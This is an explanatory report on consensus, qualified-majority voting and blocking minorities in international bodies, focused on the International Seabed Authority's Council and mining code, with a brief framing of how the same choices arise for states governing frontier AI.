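# Consensus and minority blocking power in international bodies, and their use for governing frontier AI

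## Consensus, majority votes and blocking minorities

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean. In October 2026 its 27 members met in Hobart, Australia, to consider a proposal from Argentina and Chile to protect 456,000 square kilometres of sea near the Antarctic Peninsula. The proposal failed because China and Russia objected, although one objection would have been enough to block it, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (2026).

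Under Article XII of its founding convention (printed in East Germany's official gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1982), the Commission decides "matters of substance" by consensus, and it cannot resort to a vote if consensus fails. Deciding whether a matter is one of substance also requires consensus, so a majority cannot get round an objector by relabelling the question as procedural. Lynda Goldsworthy, a researcher at the University of Tasmania, traces the rule to the older Antarctic Treaty, whose parties chose consensus to handle their legal and political differences.

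Other bodies vote, in what Posner's *Voting rules in international organizations* calls "a bewildering variety" of ways. A body decides by *consensus* when it adopts a decision without a vote because no member formally objects. *Unanimity* requires every member to vote in favour. A *simple majority* is more than half of the votes, and a *qualified majority* is some larger share, such as two-thirds or three-quarters. A *veto* is one member's power to stop a decision that would otherwise pass.

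Most bodies give each state one vote. *Weighted voting* gives members different numbers of votes, based for instance on contribution or use. At the International Monetary Fund, amendments need 85 percent of the votes, so the United States, the only member with more than 15 percent, can block one alone. A *chamber* is a group of members with a similar interest whose votes the body counts separately and who can block the whole body's decisions. The International Seabed Authority, which administers mining on the seabed beyond national waters, has chambers in its Council.

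An *opt-out* is a member's right to exempt itself from a measure the others have adopted, usually by objecting within a fixed period. The *default* is the rule or freedom that applies if the body decides nothing. In Hobart the default was the existing regime, which lets fleets keep catching up to 620,000 tonnes of krill, a small crustacean, off the Peninsula each year. Norway wanted to raise that limit and could not get consensus either.

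The krill limit is an example of a *precautionary measure*, a restriction that states adopt before anyone has proved harm, because the harm could be serious or irreversible. *Section 4. The Authority*, part of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, provides another example from the seabed regime. It allows the Council to close an area to mining where "substantial evidence indicates the risk of serious harm", a lower standard than proof of damage. Such measures are difficult to adopt under any decision rule because the burden of the restriction is immediate while the harm is still in dispute, and a member that objects to the burden can always ask for more research.

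### Silence as consent

Consensus and unanimity sound alike, and some political scientists count them as one thing. The practical difference lies in how a body treats a member that dislikes a text but not enough to stop it. Under unanimity, its abstention defeats the decision. Under consensus, its silence lets the decision through. (UN lawyers use "unanimity" more loosely, for a vote in which nobody votes against.)

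The UN Commission on International Trade Law described the UN's consensus practice in a secretariat note, UNCITRAL (2007). The chair announces that they understand the body wishes to adopt the proposal without a vote. Any delegation can prevent this by objecting or asking for a vote. If none does, the proposal is adopted, and every delegation that stayed silent counts as having taken part in the decision. A delegation that doesn't want to take part can announce that it is not participating, and the chair then treats it as absent.

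A delegation can also let a text pass and have its criticisms recorded. France did this at the trade law commission's twentieth session, when the members sent a draft convention on bills of exchange to the General Assembly. The French delegate did not oppose the consensus but asked the commission to note in its report that the draft had shortcomings that would discourage states from joining. The method can leave doubt about who agreed to what. After an earlier session, African members protested that the report described a decision as unanimous even though they had entered reservations on it.

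Chairs usually need to know about an objection before a proposal comes up for adoption, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets a timetable for finding out. It defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection". Within 14 days of receiving a proposal, the President of the Seabed Authority's Council must determine whether anyone would object. If so, the President has three days to convene a conciliation committee of at most nine Council members, which has another 14 days to find a text that nobody will oppose. If it fails, it must report the grounds of the opposition. An objector can therefore still block a proposal but has to give reasons, and the whole procedure takes about a month.

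Whether a single objection can block a decision depends on whether the body can vote when consensus fails. Most UN bodies can, so a lone objector loses. The General Assembly, for example, created an International Coffee Day in March 2026 by 150 votes to 1, with one abstention, according to a voting list in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026). Where no vote is available, as in the Antarctic commission, a single objection blocks the decision. The UNCITRAL note records the view that consensus works best as the preferred method but not the only one, since otherwise any participant can "hold the others to ransom".

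The word "consensus" is a poor guide to who can block a decision. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, a conference draft on the decision rules of 219 international organisations, gives two contrasting examples. The International Renewable Energy Agency treats consensus as achieved if no more than two members object, so it takes three to block. At the International Monetary Fund's Executive Board, the chair sums up the "sense of the meeting", meaning a position whose supporters have enough weighted votes to win if anyone called a vote. The Fund can therefore record a decision as consensual even if all the directors representing small economies dislike it. Gould concludes that the only thing the different versions share is that nobody casts a public vote.

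### The arithmetic of blocking

A *blocking minority* is the smallest group of members whose opposition stops a decision. Suppose *n* members vote and a decision needs *q* votes in favour. If *b* members vote against, at most *n* − *b* can vote for, and the decision fails once *n* − *b* is smaller than *q*. The smallest *b* for which that holds is

*n* − *q* + 1.

A 36-member council that decides by two-thirds needs 24 votes, so 13 members can block a decision (36 − 24 + 1). Under consensus, all 36 members must refrain from objecting, so by the same formula one member can block (36 − 36 + 1).

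| Body and rule | Members (*n*) | Needed (*q*) | Smallest block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36-member council, simple majority | 36 | 19 | 18 |
| 36-member council, two-thirds | 36 | 24 | 13 |
| 36-member council, three-quarters | 36 | 27 | 10 |
| UN Security Council, non-procedural matters | 15 | 9, with no permanent member against | 7, or 1 permanent member |
| 27-member body, consensus | 27 | 27 not objecting | 1 |

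A Security Council draft can fail because a permanent member vetoes it or because it gets too few votes. Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Voting System*, requires nine votes in favour, including those of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Seven of the ten elected members can therefore defeat a text that all five permanent members want. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara that had 11 votes in favour, two more than it needed, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026).

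The effect of abstentions varies between bodies. Many rules count only members "present and voting", and UN practice treats members that abstain as not voting. If six members of the 36-member council abstain, *n* falls to 30 and *q* to 20, so 11 opponents are enough to block a decision. In the Security Council the threshold stays at nine however many members abstain, so an elected member's abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A permanent member can veto a draft by voting against it, but the Council has long accepted that an abstention is not a veto. In 2020 it adopted a resolution that only one of the five permanent members had voted for.

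Some treaties apply several decision rules in sequence. The high seas treaty of 2023, whose text is in the Centre for International Law's *2023 BBNJ Agreement* (2023), provides for marine protected areas in waters that belong to no state. Its parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that they have exhausted all efforts to reach it, and then adopt the measure by a three-quarters vote. With 100 parties voting, 34 can block the first vote and 26 can block the second, so the effective blocking minority is 26. A single state cannot block the measure for the others, but for 120 days afterwards any party can opt out on listed grounds: that the decision conflicts with the treaty or with the party's rights under the law of the sea, that it discriminates unjustifiably, or that the party cannot practicably comply. The exemption lapses after three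 years unless the party renews it.

Raising *q* protects more members from being outvoted but makes every decision harder to reach. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) find all existing voting systems unsatisfactory in some way. They trace the problem to this trade-off, because it is difficult to design any rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests.

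### From unanimity to voting and back

Early international organisations worked by unanimity, on the view that nobody could bind a sovereign state against its will. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, an informal review of the literature, describes the move away from unanimity. The technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries began to decide by majority because unanimity was impractical, their remit was narrow, and the specialists who largely ran them minded being outvoted less than diplomats did. After the First World War, organisations for trade in particular commodities started to weight votes by members' exports or imports. In 1944, the founders of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank tied votes to financial stakes, while most of the new UN system adopted majority voting with one vote per state,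 and vetoes in the Security Council.

As colonies became independent and joined international bodies, the richer states were outnumbered wherever every state had one vote, and they began to press for consensus. *Decision & Democracy at the WTO* (2021), a commentary on a study by O'Hara, puts this push in the context of the New International Economic Order, a programme for changing the terms of world trade. Developing countries had passed the programme by majority vote in UN institutions. By the 1960s, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, had stopped voting on anything except waivers and the admission of new members.

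There were also less partisan reasons to prefer consensus. When the UN trade law commission first met, in 1968, it agreed to decide by consensus as far as possible and to vote only if that failed. Supporters argued that a law pushed through by a small majority would hardly be uniform. In its first four decades the commission held one formal vote, in 1978, on whether to reopen a decision about when its secretariat would move to Vienna. The General Assembly endorsed consensus decision-making in 1971, when it annexed to its rules of procedure a committee's conclusion that consensus was desirable where it helped to reach a lasting settlement of differences. Voting had not always produced results. According to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *BBNJ Agreement briefing note 3* (2026), a compromise between the United States and Canada on the width of territorial seas once missed a two-thirds majority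 by a single vote.

It is debatable how far the 1960s were the turning point. In Gould's figures, the break comes later. Consensus is the main decision rule in 27.2 percent of the organisations that states founded between 1945 and 1989, and in 60 percent of those founded between 1990 and 2012. She takes this as evidence against the usual account of decolonisation. But the two accounts may concern different things, formal rules and actual practice. Lockwood Payton (2010) points out that almost all international organisations have official voting rules and that many often decide without using them. A body that stopped voting in 1965 without amending its charter might not be counted as having changed its rule. It seems likely that practice changed first and that the founders of later organisations wrote it into their charters.

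Governments favour consensus partly because it is discreet. Novak (2013), writing on the Council of the European Union, argues that ministers avoid formal votes because a vote would reveal who had opposed the measure. Gould also thinks that democratic governments like to bargain out of their voters' sight. Consensus is under some strain at the United Nations. In a General Assembly committee in 2025, the European Union's speaker regretted that members had called a vote on "almost all previously consensual resolutions", according to a United Nations press summary. In another United Nations summary, Sweden urges two delegations to withdraw amendments to a humanitarian resolution that had enjoyed consensus for 33 years.

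### Shared resources and the four positions

Blocking matters most where states share something that none of them owns and each can use up or damage. With krill, for example, any tonne that one fleet takes is gone for the others, so every fishing state has reason to want limits on the catch and to want its own fleet exempt. Limits that bind only some states may achieve little, because the other states can take what those bound by the limits leave. A regulator therefore needs the heaviest users as members, but they often have the most to lose from a new restriction. If the body decides by consensus, any one of them can block the restriction and keep doing what is already allowed.

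The krill figures fit this pattern. The catch rose from about 126,000 tonnes in 2009 to the full 620,000 in the 2025–2026 season. As the fishery grew, the case for protection became stronger, but protection also put more income at risk. China, whose fleet took 37 percent of the catch in 2025, helped block the protected area. This does not prove that China was motivated by fishing income, since Russia also objected and China proposed a protected area of its own elsewhere.

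Many lawyers have expected problems like these to push international law away from requiring each state's consent. Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, mostly did not find this shift in competition law, climate change and terrorist financing. The formal law still required consent, but governments increasingly worked around that law through informal arrangements and unilateral action, in which consent counted for less.

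States that want common rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the training and research that produce them) would likewise have to settle who can block a decision. There are four main positions. The first is that every member should be able to block, because states are more likely to carry out rules they have accepted. The second is that members should try for consensus and, if they fail, decide by qualified majority. The third is that only the states with most at stake should be able to block, through chambers, weighted votes or vetoes. The fourth is that when members cannot agree, states that are ready to act should do so outside the body, alone or in smaller groups.

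## Who can block what at the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, based in Kingston, Jamaica, administers an area of seabed valued mainly for nodules that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The Authority has 21 exploration contracts in force, but nobody has yet mined the area commercially. Its mining code, the set of rules for mineral activities there, does not yet cover commercial extraction.

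Two treaties set the Authority's decision rules. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the Authority, and the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) rewrote much of the scheme before the Authority started work. Where the two conflict, the Agreement prevails. The Agreement also cancelled the paragraphs of the Convention that set most of the Council's voting majorities, so several thresholds in the Convention no longer apply.

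### The Assembly, the Council and the Commission

Every party to the Convention is a member of the Authority. The members are 171 states and the European Union, and each state has one vote in the Assembly. The Assembly elects the Council, sets the budget and approves the rules that the Council has adopted. The Assembly is supposed to decide by consensus. Once members have exhausted all efforts to reach consensus, they can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, as long as that majority includes more than half of the members taking part in the session. If all 171 states voted, it would take 114 votes to pass a decision and 58 to block it.

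In practice, fewer states take part than the Authority has members. *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle, 2026) reports that 49 members were at least two years behind with their contributions in July 2026, and a state that far behind can lose its vote. Only 85 states came to that month's Assembly, slightly fewer than the majority that the Convention requires for a quorum.

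The Assembly also needs a Council recommendation to act on budgets or on any matter within the Council's competence, and if it disagrees with the recommendation, it must send the matter back. Wolfrum (1995) identified this arrangement, in which one organ initiates and another decides, as a specific feature of the Authority that the Agreement had strengthened considerably. States that can block the Council can therefore keep many questions from reaching the Assembly.

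The Council has 36 seats, which the Assembly fills from five groups. The 2026 membership below comes from the International Seabed Authority's *The Council*.

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Members in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Large consumers or importers of the metals | China, Italy, Japan, Russia |
| B | 4 | States among the eight largest investors in seabed mining | France, Germany, India, South Korea |
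| C | 4 | Major exporters of the same metals from mines on land | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa |
| D | 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as island or landlocked states | Bangladesh, Brazil, Jamaica, Lesotho, Naoero (Nauru), Uganda |
| E | 18 | Any member, to balance the regions | 14 developing states, and Norway, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom |

The five groups form four chambers. Groups A, B and C are each a chamber, and the developing states in Groups D and E form the fourth, which had 20 members in 2026. The other four members of Group E belong to no chamber, so their votes count only towards the total.

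A state's power to block therefore depends on which seat it holds. Norway sits in Group E in 2026 and belongs to no chamber. In 2027 it takes over Italy's seat in Group A, where it needs only two allies to stop most decisions. Many states qualify for several groups. For example, the indicative lists in the International Seabed Authority's *Election to fill vacancies in the Council* (2026) show China and India as eligible for Groups A to D. However, a state may stand for only one group, and each group chooses its own nominees.

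The third organ is the Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts that the Council elects. It reviews applications to explore or mine, assesses environmental effects and drafts technical standards. The Convention gave it 15 members but let the Council enlarge it, and it now has 41. If consensus fails, it decides by a simple majority of those present and voting. Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Legal and Technical Commission Concludes First Part of 31st Session* (2026) reports that 33 members attended the February–March meeting, so 17 votes would have been enough for a recommendation. That is a low threshold, because the Commission's recommendation can more or less settle whether a mining plan goes ahead, as explained below.

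### The mining code: one objection is enough

The Convention lets the Council decide a few matters only by consensus. Article 161, in the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*, lists these as the rules for prospecting, exploration and exploitation, the rules for sharing the proceeds, measures to protect countries that mine on land from economic harm, and amendments to the seabed part of the Convention. The Agreement did not change this list, since it allows voting on matters of substance "except where the Convention provides for decisions by consensus in the Council".

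If 35 members of the Council want a mining code and one formally objects, the code fails. The conciliation procedure can delay this outcome but can't override the objection. As in the Antarctic commission, members can't get around an objection by reclassifying the question. When they disagree about which decision rule applies, the Convention prescribes the more demanding one unless the Council decides otherwise under that same rule.

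Only Council members have this power. The other 135 member states can ask to attend and speak when a matter particularly affects them, but they cannot vote. They also cannot stop the code later in the Assembly, because the Council applies new rules provisionally as soon as it adopts them. If the Assembly withholds its approval, the rules continue to apply provisionally until the Assembly approves them or the Council amends them.

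Amendments also require consensus, so who benefits from the requirement will change once the code is adopted. Today a state that wants no mining, or stricter conditions, can block the code. After adoption, any Council member content with the code can block attempts to tighten it. A state that accepts weak environmental standards now, hoping to improve them later, is taking a considerable risk.

This may be why delegates argue so long over review clauses. In July 2026 they could not agree on whether the first review of the code should come five years after the first mining contract or five years after commercial production begins. They also disagreed over a limit of ten years from adoption. A review would only produce proposals, though, and each amendment would again need the consent of all 36 members.

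The Council has adopted rules in this way before, for exploration of nodules in 2000 (revised in 2013), sulphide deposits in 2010 and cobalt-rich crusts in 2012. Those rules let contractors survey and sample the seabed. The unfinished rules would let them extract minerals on a commercial scale, so the expected profits and possible damage are much larger.

### Other matters: two-thirds and no chamber against

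For other questions of substance, the Council can vote once it has exhausted efforts to reach consensus. A decision then needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and no chamber may have a majority against it. If all 36 members vote, 24 must be in favor, so any 13 can block a decision. Three members can also block one if they belong to the same four-member chamber, because they are a majority of it.

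A small group of states with a shared interest can block a Council proposal even when a larger but scattered group could not. If the Council votes 33 to 3 for a proposal and the three opponents are France, India and South Korea, the proposal fails because they form a majority of Group B. But a proposal passes 24 to 12 if the opponents are two members from each of the small chambers, the four members that have no chamber, and two developing states, because no chamber has a majority against it.

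The developing states' chamber gives its members much less of an advantage. To block a decision, 11 of its 20 members must oppose it, only two fewer than the 13 opposing votes that would be needed without chambers. The chambers mostly strengthen the consumers, investors and exporters in groups A to C.

Each chamber can veto some of the Council's decisions, but not "any decision", as a passage on the discussion site UNCLOS Debate claims. The chambers play no part in questions of procedure, which the Council settles by a simple majority. On matters reserved for consensus, a single state can already block a decision. When the Commission recommends a mining plan, the chambers make it harder for the Council to reject it.

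In practice the Authority often leaves a question open when it could vote. In July 2026 the Council failed to agree on how to elect the Economic Planning Commission, a body meant to assess how seabed mining would affect developing countries with mines on land. The African Group expressed "profound regret" at yet another postponement. Elections are not on the list of matters that require consensus, so the Council could apparently have voted. But an opponent of a vote might have argued that an election procedure is a rule on "internal administration", which is on the list. Doubt on that point alone would have pushed the question back towards consensus.

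The Assembly similarly postponed for another year a review of the whole seabed regime. The Convention requires one every five years, but the last was about a decade ago. The African Group and many European and Latin American states wanted to begin, while China, Japan, India and Russia argued that a review would take time and money from work on the mining code. The Assembly could have tried a two-thirds vote, although the cost of a review would have involved the Council and the Finance Committee.

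The consensus rule for the code probably affects these other decisions. A state that loses an Assembly vote on the review can still object to the code in the Council if it has a seat there. China, Japan, India and Russia all have Council seats, so the majority has reason to avoid provoking them.

### Mining plans: the block protects the applicant

A company or state that wants to mine must submit a plan of work. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless it votes to reject it. Rejection requires two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of those voting in each chamber. The Council normally has 60 days to decide, which it can extend. If it has not decided by the deadline, the plan counts as approved.

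If every member votes, opponents need 24 votes to reject a plan, including at least three of the four in each small chamber and 11 of the 20 in the developing states' chamber. Any 13 supporters can therefore save the plan. Two supporters in the same small chamber can also save it, because a 2–2 split is not a majority for rejection, so the Council could vote 34 to 2 to reject a mine and still have to approve it. If two members of a small chamber abstain, one supporter there can be enough, because a 1–1 split is not a majority either.

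The applicant's own government may be one of those supporters. Under the 1982 text, the Council could reject a recommended plan only by consensus, excluding any state that was applying or sponsoring the applicant. The Agreement replaced that procedure with the present one, which has no such exclusion. If South Korea, which holds exploration contracts, applied to mine, its vote and one other from Group B would protect the plan. Rejection is now easier because a single friendly state usually can't prevent it, but the sponsor's ability to vote also makes it harder.

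Much therefore depends on the Commission's recommendation. If it recommends against a plan, or makes no recommendation, the Council may still approve the plan, but only with 24 votes and no chamber opposed, so three states in a small chamber could block it. If the Commission recommends approval, two states in the same chamber could prevent the Council from rejecting the plan. An applicant can challenge the Council's disapproval through the Convention's dispute procedures.

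A reasonable argument for this kind of presumption is that exploration is expensive, and a company would hesitate to pay for years of it if a political majority could refuse the mine at the end. But the presumption protects the environment only if the Commission applies strict criteria, and those criteria have to come from the code. Even without a code, a separate two-year deadline can oblige the Council to consider a mining plan.

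The Council also tends to follow the Commission on lesser matters. In July 2026 it extended three exploration contracts, held by German, Chinese and Nauruan contractors, as the Commission had recommended. The Nauruan contractor, Nauru Ocean Resources, was in litigation with the Authority over an inquiry into its compliance. Several states said the extension did not prejudge the inquiry, and Costa Rica and Chile wanted a contractor's record to count in such decisions. Members had limited room to refuse, because under the Agreement the Council "shall" grant an extension if the contractor has tried in good faith to meet its obligations but could not finish for reasons beyond its control.

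### Emergency orders

The Council can issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend operations, to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The two treaties set quite different voting rules for these orders. The 1982 text required three-quarters of the votes, and an order lapsed after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus. With all 36 members voting, ten could block an order, and a single member could make it lapse by objecting to its confirmation.

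The Agreement cancelled the paragraph that contained both conditions. An emergency order now appears to fall under the general rule, which requires a two-thirds majority and no chamber opposed. This makes an order easier to prevent, since three states in a small chamber can block it. But once the Council has suspended a mine, the suspension can last more than 30 days without every member agreeing to continue it. The same rule applies when the Council closes an area because of evidence that mining there risks serious harm.

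Speed is another difficulty. The Council met in March and July in 2026 and has set the same two months for 2027. In July delegates discussed who could act between sessions but did not settle the question. Proposals included temporary measures by a compliance committee, a power for the Secretary-General, and a rotating subgroup of the Council that could meet at short notice. One delegation insisted that only the Council could issue or suspend an emergency order.

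The table sets out the Council's rules on the assumption that all 36 members vote and that the chambers have their 2026 membership.

| Decision | What it needs | Smallest block | If blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt or amend the mining code | No objection | 1 | Existing rules stay |
| Other matters of substance, including emergency orders | 24 votes, and no chamber with a majority against | 3, in one small chamber | No action |
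| Reject a plan that the Commission recommends | 24 votes, and a majority in every chamber | 2, in one small chamber | The plan goes ahead |
| Approve a plan that the Commission does not recommend | 24 votes, and no chamber with a majority against | 3, in one small chamber | The plan fails |
| Procedure | 19 votes | 18 | No action |

### The vote of 1982 and the renegotiation

The Convention came out of a UN conference that began in 1973 and tried to settle everything by consensus. In April 1982 the United States asked for a vote on the finished text. The conference adopted it by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against. Most abstainers were industrial states, including the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Soviet Union.

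In July of that year President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign, for reasons that all concerned seabed mining. He objected to limits on production, the compulsory transfer of private technology, the lack of assured access for future miners, and a procedure by which amendments could bind the United States without its consent. He also objected that the United States would not have a role in decision-making that matched its interests.

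The Council designed in 1982 already had 36 seats and similar groups, but the groups were used only for elections. Most important questions outside the consensus list needed three-quarters of the votes, so ten members could block them. Under the regional shares that members later agreed on, the Western group and Japan together have nine seats, one too few to block a decision. The United States could have stopped the mining code on its own, since the code needed consensus even then, but on nearly everything else it would have needed allies beyond the Western group and Japan.

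By 1990 the Convention had still not entered into force, and the UN Secretary-General opened informal talks to bring in the states that had stayed out. The General Assembly adopted the resulting Agreement in July 1994, and in its resolution cited "a growing reliance on market principles" to justify the changes. The Agreement turned groups A, B and C into chambers, which cut the number of states needed to block a decision on most matters from ten to three. It also made the Authority's Assembly dependent on the Council and dropped a review conference that could eventually have imposed amendments on states that had not accepted them.

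Other concessions concerned money. The 1982 text had required states to finance a first mine for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. The Agreement removed this duty and required the Enterprise to begin with joint ventures. It also replaced compulsory technology transfer with purchases on commercial terms, dropped the production limits and restricted subsidies. Its rule for entry into force protected industrial states by requiring acceptance by 40 states, including seven from a list of early seabed investors, five of them developed countries. The Agreement took effect in July 1996.

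The Agreement also changed who is guaranteed a seat in Group A. The 1982 text had guaranteed one to the largest consumer of the metals. The Agreement instead gives it to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, if that state wants it. That state was the United States, and because the date is fixed, later changes in the world economy cannot affect its claim to the seat. The old wording would now favour China, which accounted for 50.6 percent of world consumption in 2020–2024 against 4.3 percent for the United States, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Indicative list of member states of the ISA* (2026). Italy has agreed to give up its own seat in Group A if the United States joins.

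### Did the lack of weighted voting keep the United States out?

The Authority gives every state one vote, whatever its economy or its investment in mining, and this partly explains why the United States stayed out in 1982. One of Reagan's objections concerned influence over decisions, and he had some grounds for it, because the Western group could not block a decision in the Council by itself. His other objections, such as the one to the duty to transfer technology, would have remained under any voting system.

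That explanation fails for the years since 1994. The Agreement did not introduce weighted voting, and each Council member still has one vote. The United States still signed it in July 1994, and President Clinton sent both treaties to the Senate that October. The chambers had given the larger industrial states much of what weighted votes would have given them. With its reserved seat, the United States could block the mining code by itself, and could block most other matters of substance with two other members of Group A.

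The United Kingdom and West Germany had similar complaints and also declined to sign in 1982. The United Kingdom and Germany later joined under the 1994 rules, without extra votes. Both sit on the Council in 2026, though the United Kingdom doesn't belong to a chamber.

The United States has stayed out since then because its Senate has not consented to the Convention. Consent requires two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of 100 can block it. In Kingston in July 2026, American delegates said that the seabed rules are a contract that binds only those who have joined, complained of excessive delay, and opposed broad moratoriums and rules that would favour companies with state subsidies. None of these objections concerned voting weights. The United States is now considering applications to mine under its own law. It is impossible to know whether chambers alone would have won over the Reagan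 administration in 1982, because the 1994 negotiators changed the voting rules and the economic terms together.

### The mining code after July 2026

The Council's members discussed 29 of 32 outstanding issues in March 2026, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations on the Mining Code*. They had a third revision of the complete draft when they met again from 13 to 24 July, but they neither adopted it nor set a date for adopting it.

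Delegates did narrow some differences, according to Tsioumanis and colleagues. They agreed that the Authority should consider a mining plan only after adopting an environmental management plan for that region and type of mineral. They supported a general ban on monopolies, with the details to follow in separate standards, and moved whistle-blower protection into a policy for the whole Authority. They also made progress on the meaning of "effective control" of a contractor, which determines which state has to sponsor and supervise the company. They agreed to judge this by looking at the facts of who controls it.

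The list of open questions is longer. Delegates disagreed about who should pay for environmental damage, on what legal basis, and whether anyone can put a price on damage to ecosystems that scientists barely know. They had not agreed how to share the proceeds, and some doubted that much would be left after compensating countries with mines on land. They had also not agreed whether a contractor who completes a pilot phase needs the Council's approval to begin commercial production, or whether independent experts should monitor the effects of mining alongside the contractor. Environmental thresholds and many of the technical standards were also unfinished.

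Most of these disputes would be manageable if a two-thirds majority could settle them, but under consensus any one of them could lead a member to refuse the entire code. The members also want different things from the talks. Japan and China pressed for the code, and Uganda reminded the others that the code's purpose is to enable mining. Monaco considered the text far from ready, and 46 states now support a moratorium or pause. Malawi wanted the timetable to depend on finishing the substantive discussions, whereas Naoero, which sponsors a contractor, complained that there was no clear deadline. Many contractors have been spending less on exploration than they planned, and they blame the lack of rules for extraction.

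The Council did agree to ask the Secretariat for a draft roadmap by 31 October 2026, with members' comments due by 31 December. It also asked for a new negotiating text at least six weeks before the next session, which runs from 8 to 19 March 2027. The roadmap is meant to contain milestones towards "timely adoption", but missing them has no legal consequence.

The way it reached this decision drew complaints. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 24 July 2026* (2026) reports that delegates spent the last day of the July session in closed meetings on the budget, the Commission's work, the Economic Planning Commission and the roadmap. The final public meeting ran from 10:45 pm to 12:01 am. Tsioumanis and colleagues report that many members and observers were dismayed that the Council used that last hour to adopt several decisions it had never discussed in plenary. One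 observer objected to the "normalization of closed-door meetings" on matters that concern humanity's common heritage.

The complaint is partly fair, although no Council member lost its right to object, since the decisions still had to pass in the public meeting. Consensus also predictably leads to private talks, because if any member can stop a text, someone has to find out what each of them would accept, and delegates concede more easily when nobody is taking notes. These talks disadvantage everyone outside the room, including observers and the public. When the talks on the Economic Planning Commission broke down, neither account of that day named the states that had held out, so those states did not have to defend their position in public.

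## The case for deciding by consensus

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and no world government can make a state join a regime or apply its rules. Supporters of consensus conclude that it is better to win over a reluctant member than to outvote it and risk having it leave or ignore the result. Van den Bossche, in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, makes this case for the World Trade Organization (WTO). Consensus gives every member an equal voice, at least in theory, and makes negotiations less confrontational. Above all, Van den Bossche argues, it makes decisions more legitimate and members more likely to comply with them. Maggi and Morelli's *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* formally models the compliance problem, assuming that nobody can force a country to follow a collective decision.

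Some states will join a body only if they can block its decisions. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) gives the example of the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produce aluminium ore. Australia was the only developed country among the founders and wanted decisions to be unanimous. The others agreed because they wanted Australia as a member.

The power to block also gives an isolated member something to bargain with. When France, Britain and the United States began bombing Libya in 2011, France did not want NATO to have political control of the campaign. Turkey did, because NATO decides by consensus and Turkey could then have limited what France did. When France held out, Turkey blocked NATO's planning. Whether that was protection or obstruction depends largely on one's view of the campaign.

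### India's defence

India has lately been the most prominent defender of consensus, and the state that others most often accuse of abusing it. Some WTO members want to add the Investment Facilitation for Development agreement, which is meant to increase foreign investment, to the organisation's rules. The agreement is "plurilateral", meaning that it binds only the members that sign it. It has the support of 129 members, according to The Indian Express' *India & most WTO members remain at loggerheads on plurilateral pacts*, but the WTO can add such agreements only by consensus. India alone opposed it at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026.

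India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, told the conference that consensus "is the bedrock of the WTO's legitimacy", as Mint's *India warns against forced rules, flags WTO legitimacy risks at ministerial meet* reports. He said members must keep the sovereign right not to be bound by rules they do not agree to. In another session he called consensus non-negotiable, according to News On AIR's *Commerce Minister Piyush Goyal Stresses Trust as Key to Revitalising WTO Decision-Making* (2026).

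The appeal to sovereignty does not fit this case well, since the investment agreement would not bind India. India's better argument is that such agreements can affect members that stay out. In a submission described in The Indian Express' *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026), India told the WTO that staying out of an agreement "should not prejudice the rights or interests of non-participating members". It said a growing number of such agreements could use up money that the WTO now spends on technical assistance, and draw negotiators away from the questions that matter to poorer members.

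In that September 2026 submission, India also softened its position by proposing safeguards that could let plurilateral agreements into the WTO's rules. In July the European Union, Canada, Cambodia, Gambia and others had accused India of holding up reform. Supporters of consensus can cite the shift as a block working as intended, since the holdout named its terms and the majority had to consider them. But India moved after a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies and talks with China, which backs the investment agreement, so diplomacy elsewhere probably explains part of the change. Critics in India include Mehta (2026), who argues in *India's WTO Paradox* that resisting these agreements clashes with the country's own economic reforms.

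India has made the same case in the talks on a plastics treaty. In Nairobi in June 2026, its delegate, Adarsh Swaika, said that deciding by consensus would ensure "complete collective ownership among member states", according to ANI's *India Seeks Plastic Pollution Consensus, Safeguards Development Rights* (2026). At the same meeting, India rejected any cap on the production of primary polymers, the raw material of plastics. India's interest in the rule doesn't refute its argument, but a state that expects to lose a vote would probably praise consensus whatever its merits.

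### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out a way to weigh these merits in their book *The Calculus of Consent*. In one of its chapters, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), they imagine a person choosing a decision rule for a group of *N* members, of whom some number must agree before the group acts. They consider two costs:

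- *External costs* are what the person expects to lose through decisions that others take against their interests. If any one member could order road repairs at everyone's expense, each would order too many. These costs fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, because the person can then stop any decision that would hurt them.
- *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and the value of the bargains that members never manage to strike. They rise as more members have to agree.

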